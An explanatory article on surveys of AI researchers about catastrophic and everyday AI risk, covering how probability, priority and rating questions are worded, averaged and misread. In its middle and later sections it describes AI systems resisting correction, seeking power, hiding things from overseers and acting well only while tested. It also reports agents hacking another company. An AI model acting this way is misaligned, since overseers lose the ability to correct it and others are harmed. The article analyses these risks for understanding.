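# Expert surveys on the dangers of AI and robotics: catastrophe, present harms and how the disagreement is measured

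## How specialists are asked about danger

Since about 2012, researchers have surveyed people who build, study and forecast artificial intelligence (AI) and robots about the harm these technologies could do. The questions cover harms already under way, such as fraud, false information, lost jobs and workplace injuries, and harms that have not yet occurred, up to human extinction. The public usually hears about the results one number at a time.

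Two surveys whose results seem to clash asked AI researchers different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The survey polled 2,778 researchers, and the median answer put a 5% chance on human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. About 3% named existential risk, which the London team took to mean catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. In newer answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10%, according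 to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

Both results can be true, because the first is a probability and the second is a share of people. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about forged videos because they already exist.

The 3% does not show whether the respondents behind the 5% were sincere, partly because the two teams polled different samples. People also rarely worry in proportion to expected deaths. A 5% chance that all of the roughly eight billion people alive die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than forged videos will cause, so a critic could argue that anyone who means the 5% ought to name extinction first. But worry also depends on how near a harm is, whether the person has seen it happen and whether she can do anything about it.

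### Probability, priority and agreement

In a probability question, the respondent gives the chance, in per cent, that an event will happen. Pollsters can compare and average the answers and, if the event has a date, score them after it passes. But they cannot tell how much thought went into an answer. An answer of 5% may come from a long chain of reasoning or be shorthand for "unlikely but not impossible".

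Estimates also depend on what respondents are asked to assume. In one question, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone who sees a 50% chance that anyone ever builds such machines, a 10% chance of extinction if they do, and no chance otherwise would answer 10% with that assumption and 5% without it.

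O'Donovan and colleagues object to the survey format itself. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, hides how unsure they are and how much their views vary, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The complaint about variety is fair against anyone who quotes only a median, but less fair against the surveys themselves, since they collect the full spread of answers, which can be published.

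In a priority question, the respondent instead picks the risk that worries her most or ranks several. Her answer shows the order of her worries but not how far apart they are. Someone who names job losses might put the probability of extinction at 0% or 30%. If every respondent ranked extinction second, it would score zero in a tally of first choices. When people answer in their own words, the researchers must also decide which answers to group together. The London team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%), although all three relate to the fear that people will lose control of AI.

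The third format asks people to rate a statement or scenario on a scale of words, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or no concern to extreme concern. People answer such questions quickly, and pollsters can put the same ones to the public. But the words don't correspond to fixed quantities. When Grace and colleagues had researchers rate how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, they acknowledged that they could not tell whether a high rating meant "likely", "disastrous" or both.

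An October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers has the same weakness. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of them found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Respondents may have attached different probabilities to "very plausible", perhaps as low as 15%, and nobody can check in five years whether there was a "major risk".

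### Ten invented respondents

Suppose a pollster puts one probability question and one priority question to ten researchers. The people and their answers are invented.

| Respondent | Chance that AI causes human extinction | Greatest worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | Exaggerated claims |
| B | 0% | Fraud |
| C | 1% | False information |
| D | 2% | Biased decisions |
| E | 5% | Job losses |
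| F | 5% | False information |
| G | 10% | Criminal use |
| H | 20% | Power in a few companies |
| I | 30% | Surveillance by dictators |
| J | 70% | Extinction |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. With ten people, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which here is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which here is 143 divided by 10, or 14.3%. Four of the ten people gave 10% or more, and one of the ten named extinction as the greatest worry.

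An editor could accurately report the results in four ways: researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5%, their mean estimate is 14%, four in ten put the chance at 10% or more, and nine in ten worry more about something else.

J's answer accounts for most of the gap between the median and the mean. The mean would rise to 17.3% if J had answered 100% and fall to 8.1% if J had not responded, but the median would stay at 5% in both cases. Real answers are similarly skewed. In the 2023 ESPAI, the mean for the general question was 16.2%, about three times the median. The median is therefore the safer guide to what a typical respondent thinks, since a few careless or extreme answers hardly change it. The case for the mean is stronger when someone must act on the group's combined opinion and has no reason to trust one member over another, because the mean gives J's high estimate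 and A's low one equal weight.

The share of respondents above a threshold shows how common serious concern is, but it depends on the threshold the pollster chose. The wording of the threshold also matters, because people like round numbers. If "10% or more" becomes "more than 10%", G, who answered exactly 10%, is no longer counted, and the share falls to three in ten. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same result.

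Professionals also confuse shares with probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys of predictions, asked its standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario and reworded it after criticism. The expected share can be very different from the probability, because a panelist could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and still see almost no chance that a majority will.

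### Unsure people and people who disagree

A mean of 50% can come from ten people who each say 50%, or from five who say 0% and five who say 100%. Everyone in the first group agrees but is unsure, while everyone in the second is certain and half of them are badly wrong. The difference matters to anyone acting on the answers, because new evidence might move the whole first group at once, whereas with the second it would be more useful to find out which belief separates the two camps.

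Surveys show that AI researchers disagree with each other about the danger and that many are also unsure themselves. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Hanania, cites figures from researchers who answered in December 2024. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. But about three quarters put it at 25% or less, so most at least agree that the worst outcome is not the most likely one, and Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field cannot agree on anything. Individual uncertainty was also common in 2023, when 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad long-run result.

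### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

Disempowerment means that people survive but lose control over their future, for instance to AI systems they can no longer overrule. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of equally permanent and severe disempowerment. The ESPAI question combines the two in the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who answers 10% may therefore mean 1% for extinction and 9% for disempowerment, and the pollster cannot separate them. Respondents may also disagree about whether disempowerment includes a future in which humanity willingly hands over control.

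Catastrophe, meaning mass harm short of extinction, has no agreed threshold. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a far lower threshold for catastrophe. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of others. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in financial loss. The 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to reach that level between 2025 and 2030 if nothing much changes. A severe hurricane can cost 100 billion dollars, so a report that experts see "a more than 10% chance of AI catastrophe"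 may refer to a loss the world has absorbed before.

The definitions also overlap without either containing the other. The ESPAI question, unlike the institute's, would count a permanent takeover in which nobody dies. It would not count a disaster that kills a billion people and from which the rest recover, which the institute's would. Time limits differ as well. The Delphi study uses five years, the general ESPAI question has no limit, and another version of it uses a hundred years. Logic fixes the order of two answers only when one event includes the other over the same period. For example, nobody can consistently think extinction by 2100 is more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity by then.

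### Who answers

Most of the figures that newspapers attribute to "AI experts" come from surveys of people who have published research papers. AI Impacts invites people who have published at six leading AI venues, and the London team wrote to people who had posted preprints in four fields of computer science. Most of the London respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Portfolio notes that the latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) probably underrepresents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

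Their absence could matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample is too small to measure this difference reliably.

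AI safety specialists, who study how to keep AI systems under control and out of harmful hands, are a much smaller group. Many entered the field because they already thought the danger was large, so a high estimate from them partly reflects who chose the work. Roboticists are barely represented in the best-known results. None of ESPAI's six venues specializes in robotics, and the London team's four fields did not include it.

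Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and few of them work on AI. Their answers are not always more cautious than the specialists'. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from specialists and 2037 from members of the public.

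The public has mostly answered in words rather than probabilities. The polling company Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico in September 2026. In every country, more than half saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (Dima, 2026, *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*). On average, 12% agreed that it would "almost certainly" happen, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian account of the poll. That 12% is the share of people who are nearly sure of destruction, so it can't be compared with the researchers' median of 10%, which is the probability that the researcher in the middle gives to the worst outcome.

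### Building a technology and forecasting its effects

Grace and colleagues count AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because these researchers know what current systems can do, where they fail and how fast they have improved. The team also warns that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and cites earlier studies in which specialists predicted poorly in their own subjects.

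Part of the reason is that researchers get little practice at judging AI's long-term effects. A researcher who trains a model learns within days or weeks whether it works and corrects her judgement accordingly, but hardly anyone scores her guess about what AI will do to society in thirty years. The effects also depend on laws, markets, wars and users' habits, about which a degree in computer science teaches little. Human extinction has never happened, so neither researchers nor superforecasters can start, as forecasters usually do, from how often it has occurred.

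O'Donovan and colleagues draw on an older finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. If that holds for AI, we should be somewhat suspicious when someone who builds it confidently estimates the danger, whether the estimate is 0% or 90%. Pooling many answers helps to a degree. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy guesses has come fairly close to the truth in other settings. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person, and researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may well make some of the same errors.

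## The case that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

The best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from the fact that people seldom manage to specify everything they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, summarized it in 2014. He argued that if a system's objective covers only some of the things people care about, the system will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a delivery company tells a planning program to make deliveries as fast as possible but doesn't mention that drivers need sleep. The program will choose a timetable that leaves no time for sleep, because that timetable is the fastest. More generally, such a program gives no weight to anything its objective omits, so it will sacrifice any amount of those things for the slightest gain in what the objective includes.

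At a delivery company this is easy to fix, because a manager sees the timetable and adds a rule. The worry is about systems that are better than people at planning, persuasion, programming and science. Such a system could work out that a manager who dislikes the timetable will change the objective, and that the old objective will then go unmet. Staying switched on, gaining money and computing power, and keeping the manager uninformed would help with almost any objective, including a dull one. The system could therefore resist correction because it gets in the way of fast deliveries, even if the system had no malice and didn't value its own survival. If it were more capable than the people trying to stop it, they might fail.

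Developers might also get only one attempt at making advanced AI safe. Engineers made flying safe largely by investigating crashes, but if an AI system took lasting control, nobody would be able to apply the lessons from that failure.

How much risk this implies depends on how likely each step is. Suppose a survey respondent gives an 80% chance that systems more capable than people will arrive, a 40% chance that such systems would have badly wrong goals, a 40% chance that people would then fail to correct them, and a 40% chance that the resulting loss would be permanent and severe enough to count as existential. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 gives about 5%, which happens to be the median answer in the 2023 ESPAI. If she raises each 40% to 60%, she gets 17%. If she lowers each to 20%, she gets 0.6%. Moderate differences on the last three steps can therefore produce estimates almost thirty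 times apart, and someone who thinks each of those steps is unlikely can still arrive at 5%.

Proponents add that a danger this large deserves priority even if it is unlikely, because a small chance of extinction still means an enormous number of expected deaths, not counting the people who would never be born. They compare this to aviation, where no authority would let passengers board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

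Such arithmetic can be abused when a danger is as unlikely as one in a trillion, because a large enough imagined loss makes any probability look important. Few people, though, would ignore a 1% or 5% chance of death in their own lives. A better objection is that priority also depends on whether anyone can reduce the risk, and what would be lost by doing so. Research into controlling AI is fairly easy to justify by that standard because its cost is small compared with the possible loss. A halt to AI development is harder to justify on these grounds alone, because if AI would have helped to find new medicines, people would die for lack of them during the delay.

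Some people who fear a loss of control picture it happening gradually, without a system that plots against its makers. In *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the L.A. Times quotes David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, as saying that people increasingly leave decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and that they hand over more power as AI takes on more of the economy. On this account, each step can look sensible to the person who takes it, but people end up unable to reverse the combined result.

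According to the same article, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. This is evidence for the early part of the argument, since the agents pursued a goal by means that people would have forbidden, but it is much weaker evidence for the later part, because people discovered the attack and stepped in.

### How many researchers accept the argument

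AI Impacts gave researchers a summary of Russell's version of the argument, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 41% called it a very important problem and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. In 2016, 39% gave one of those two answers.

Slightly more than half of the respondents therefore agreed that the problem matters a good deal, which is a weaker claim than that it could end humanity. A researcher could take Russell's argument to describe video feeds that maximise viewing time and make viewers miserable, and still call the problem very important. Most respondents also thought the problem was harder than others in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now. Perhaps some expect the dangerous systems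 to come later, or doubt that anyone can make much progress before those systems exist.

The 2023 round also asked about some of the separate steps, and support for them varied. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought it likely or very likely that some would frequently surprise people. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. Researchers were much less sure that AI systems would "take actions to attain power", the only one of the 11 listed traits for which the median answer was below an even chance. The argument about resisting correction depends heavily on that trait, although a danger that materialises a third of the time would still be serious.

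Other answers suggest some impatience with the subject. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This can be reconciled with the 54% who rated Russell's problem so highly if respondents took "people" to mean the general public, whose fears they may consider misinformed even when they share some of them.

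### Müller and Bostrom's poll

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about catastrophe before AI Impacts did. In 2012 and 2013 they polled four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. In all, 170 people answered.

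Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents gave 18% to existential catastrophe.

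The 18% is the mean of the probabilities respondents gave, not the share of experts who expected a catastrophe. The average varied widely between the four groups: 24% among people from the AGI conferences, 18% among those from the philosophy conference, 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 respondents, which raised the overall mean. Giving each group equal weight would have produced 14%.

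The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised a related doubt in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He noted that only 29 of the 170 respondents belonged to the group of leading, most-cited authors, and that people who specialise in AGI might be predisposed to expect HLMI early. Walsh was writing about dates, but the same concern applies to judgments of danger, since someone who chooses to work on AGI probably takes its power more seriously than a colleague who works on image compression. The poll can't show whether that makes the AGI researchers biased or better informed. The 8% is the better figure for the views of prominent AI researchers in general, though it comes from only 29 people.

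### Four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

For ESPAI, AI Impacts invites everyone who published at certain venues in a given year, rather than a mixture of groups. In the first round, in 2016, the venues were NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted replied, or 21%. The 2022 round went to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences (NIPS had been renamed NeurIPS), and 738 replied, some only in part. In 2023 AI Impacts widened the invitation to six venues and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people it contacted.

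The latest round used the same six venues. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 responses. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for the analysis.

Each of the first three rounds included a question much like Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave that outcome 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

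In 2022 AI Impacts added direct questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The general version asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause such an outcome, while a second version gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, which uses the general wording plus "within the next 100 years". Each respondent saw only one version.

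| Question | Round | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2022 | 5% | 14% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2023 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 2022 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, control version | 2022 | 10% | 20.5% |
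| Extinction or disempowerment, control version | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 38% and 51% of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on which of four questions was used. The share was 38% for the question with five outcomes and 41% to 51% for the three direct versions. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart give the same range in the later journal version of the paper.

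Some of the rows seem inconsistent with each other. Extinction from failing to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the control question should draw answers no higher than the general one. It drew higher answers both times, perhaps because naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The question with five outcomes should also draw fairly high answers, because respondents may assume that HLMI exists, yet in 2023 its mean was well below those of the direct questions. People who must divide 100% among five outcomes, three of them neutral or good, perhaps leave less for the worst than people who consider it by itself. The difference between 5% and 10% in any single row therefore deserves little weight. Critics have also attacked the survey's wording and response rate on other grounds, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) replies that misunderstandings have led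 people to underrate its methods.

Still, the answers are hard to dismiss entirely. The median answer to four questions put to thousands of researchers was never below 5%, and results for the two direct questions from 2022 were nearly the same a year later. The 2022 figures alone would have been weak evidence, because only 149 people answered the general version and 162 answered the version about control. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version and 661 answered the one about control.

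The researchers' estimates ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which puts the general question to 241 language models and compares their answers with the researchers'. In 2023, the middle half of the researchers' answers spanned 19 percentage points for the general question and 29 for the control version.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought a good long-run outcome from HLMI was more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. One in ten of all respondents put that chance at 25% or more.

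#### Did researchers become more worried in 2024?

The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents favour round numbers, so when many answer 5% and many answer 10%, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as half of the group is at 10% or above. In 2023, the share at 10% or above was a little below half for the general question. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three direct versions gave at least 10%. The median could therefore have doubled because fewer than one researcher in ten changed their mind.

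That leaves a modest rise in concern, which may be real or may come from a change in who replied. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the rounds. Researchers had also watched AI improve for another year, which probably affected some of their estimates. Concern was about as high in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and had not faded by the end of 2024, so the 2023 results were not just a brief panic after the release.

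#### Support for safety research

ESPAI also asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. In 2016 about half of the respondents said "more" or "much more". The share was 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. This is the nearest to a consensus of all the survey's findings on risk, and it doesn't depend on respondents' ability to estimate the probability of extinction.

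But the definition of safety research is broad, covering any AI research that aims mainly at reducing risks. The examples include making machine-learning systems easier to interpret, policy research on the public benefits of AI, and work on long-term existential risks. In 2023 about half of the respondents saw a version that added work on bias and fairness, and their answers hardly differed from those of the rest. Somebody who considers extinction absurd could still answer "much more". The 72% therefore shows that researchers want more effort on making AI safe, but it is weaker evidence of which dangers they have in mind.

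### People who study AI risk for a living

AI safety specialists give higher estimates than other AI researchers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% for humanity having done too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not having done what the people deploying them intended.

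His wording covers extinction but could also include a future in which people live on comfortably but miss most of what was possible. The figures also depend on who replied. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* had correctly predicted that people at MIRI would give much higher estimates than the other respondents.

That year, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to say which scenario was the most likely explanation. The choices included a takeover by a single superintelligent system, a slower loss of control to many systems that seek influence, a society that pursues easily measured targets until it can no longer change course, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. Seventy-five of the 135 people they contacted replied. Respondents did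 not clearly favor any one scenario, and many gave substantial weight to scenarios that were not on the list.

Specialists can have good reason to think AI could cause a catastrophe even if they disagree about how, though a sceptic could take the disagreement as a sign that they are more attached to the conclusion than to any reason for it. A doctor can be confident that a heavy smoker will die early without knowing whether the cause will be cancer, a stroke or heart disease, because smoking raises the risk of all three. But doctors have records of millions of smokers' deaths. AI safety specialists have no such record, so their confidence has to come from general arguments like Russell's. The disagreement also matters for policy, because a measure that prevents one kind of catastrophe may do nothing about the others. For example, better control of an AI system's goals would not prevent a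 dictator from misusing it.

A more recent poll, from February 2026, covered attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk. The organisers published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The published summary doesn't name AI as the cause, so the figures may include engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They are higher than ESPAI's, even though ESPAI's general question has no time limit.

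#### Selection for concern

One objection is that many of these specialists were worried about AI before they entered the field, so their concern is weaker evidence of danger. Similarly, philosophers who specialise in religion believe in God far more often than other philosophers do, but few atheists treat this as good evidence that God exists.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, who answered an adapted version of ESPAI's general question before the event began. Their median answer was between 40% and 60% and their mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% among the AI researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2023. The paper gives self-selection as a likely reason for the gap. It also notes that the wording was slightly different, that the audience chose from ranges whereas ESPAI's respondents typed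 a number, and that the audience was asked more than two years later. The gap is not evidence that the audience knew more about extinction risk than the AI researchers did.

The objection weakens the specialists' evidence but does not eliminate it. Some specialists presumably entered the field because the arguments convinced them, and arguments can be convincing because they are right. Grace and colleagues found that ESPAI respondents who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, or high estimates may lead people to think about it more. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning people to study the question.

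Selection also affects ESPAI's respondents, in the other direction. A young researcher who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone may decide not to help build it, and so never publish at ICML. Those who stay have careers, and sometimes shares, that depend on the technology being worth building. The size of this effect is hard to judge, but it means that AI researchers are not a neutral group against which to measure the safety specialists' bias. A sensible reader would put little weight on the specialists' exact medians and more on their reasons, which anyone can check.

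Specialists at AI companies have recently made their own estimates public. The L.A. Times reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate covers a much shorter period than ESPAI's questions and excludes disempowerment, so it is more alarming than the same 10% from an ESPAI respondent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

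People inside the companies may have seen systems that outsiders have not. But reporters heard from Hubinger and Christiano because they chose to speak. A colleague who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% has little reason to announce it, and newspapers would probably not report it.

### What open letters add

Open letters have the same weakness on a larger scale. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of people, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists.

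Unlike ESPAI's anonymous respondents, the people who signed this list can be asked to explain themselves and held to what they said. They put their reputations behind the statement and show colleagues that it is possible to say the same thing without looking eccentric. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* gives this as its purpose, noting that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The statement also made it hard to maintain that only outsiders to the field took extinction seriously.

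The open letter does not show how common that view is, because it records only agreement. The organisers may know how many people they approached, but readers cannot see how many refused, and researchers who think the statement is nonsense have no way to register their disagreement. A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the probability at 1% can reasonably sign, since governments prepare for pandemics at lower odds, and so can someone who puts it at 90%. The word "priority" is just as open to interpretation, because signers can endorse it without supporting any particular law or budget.

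Some newspapers suggested that the company heads signed the statement for publicity, or to encourage rules that would burden smaller competitors. It is reasonable to suspect executives of such motives, but these hardly explain why a hundred professors signed.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter, has the same limits as evidence of what the field believes. ESPAI is more useful here because it also counts the people who disagree. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Faster and slower progress each got 34% of answers, and the current pace got 29%. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9% in a year.

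## The case that the pressing problems are ordinary ones

Many specialists think the most pressing AI harms are familiar ones, such as fraud, propaganda, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some also think the fear of extinction rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, saying that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program can beat every human player without choosing its opponents or caring whether anyone switches it off. If Etzioni is right, a machine could be far more intelligent and still do only what people ask of it.

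Intelligence and autonomy are different, but people can give an intelligent system autonomy, and companies have commercial reasons to do so. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that hacked into another company in 2026 had enough autonomy to break the law, whether or not they count as intelligent.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a fuller version of the view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, rather than something like a new species, and that its effects depend on who uses it and how. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that a normal technology can still surprise everyone.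 Few people foresaw, for example, that chatbots that flatter their users would harm some users' mental health.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps that news about AI tends to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations learn to use the products and rearrange their work around them. The last step can take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and train and organise workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They therefore argue that a sudden advance in a laboratory would not suddenly transform the world, and that people would have time to notice and correct problems.

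One of their examples of a present harm is a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This helped it identify cases in old records, but a doctor who has already prescribed the drugs doesn't need a warning. Such failures could cost lives, but hospitals can prevent them with better testing, which doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

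Narayanan and Kapoor treat deliberate misuse similarly. Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee into revealing her password. He can ask an AI system to collect what she has posted about herself online, and then to write her a friendly, persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the system can't distinguish a fraudulent email from marketing. Training AI systems to refuse harmful requests will therefore stop only some criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would rely on checks when someone tries to buy the materials.

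This argument is convincing for fraud, where defenders have had decades to learn from attacks that each did limited damage. It is less convincing for an engineered disease, because a single failure of the checks could kill millions of people before anyone could improve them.

The two authors also answer Russell's worry about systems that pursue an objective too literally. They argue that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone puts a similar system in charge of a factory. A system that lacks common sense should therefore never gain much power.

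But a system with plenty of common sense might realise that people are testing it, and behave well until they trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect deception. In the guide they go further and write that controlling AI whose goals don't match people's "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, known for a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, disputes both this and the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

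The authors think that if AI is a normal technology, the most important dangers are gradual ones such as entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, inequality and the decline of a free press. People and organisations cause these harms by pursuing their own interests, and AI amplifies the harms. But the authors admit in the guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Someone who finds their account more plausible therefore still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for the possibility that it is wrong.

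### The charge of speculation

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and further research could establish this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected only the limits of their measurements, and better measurements soon settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals in the same category as the asteroid, since it depends on assumptions about future systems that may turn out to be false.

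The distinction helps show where research would be useful, but it is a much weaker reason to worry less in the meantime. Until the better measurements arrived, people in the asteroid's possible path had as much reason to prepare as for any other 2% danger. The AI Futures Project similarly complains that the authors create a category of speculative risks and then give it low priority. The authors' policy advice partly answers this, since they want governments to fund research on the risks and improve society's ability to cope with surprises.

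They also object to the probabilities themselves. People who forecast extinction have no earlier cases to count and no exact model, such as the rules that let a poker player work out the chance of a flush. Their estimates are therefore only personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more.

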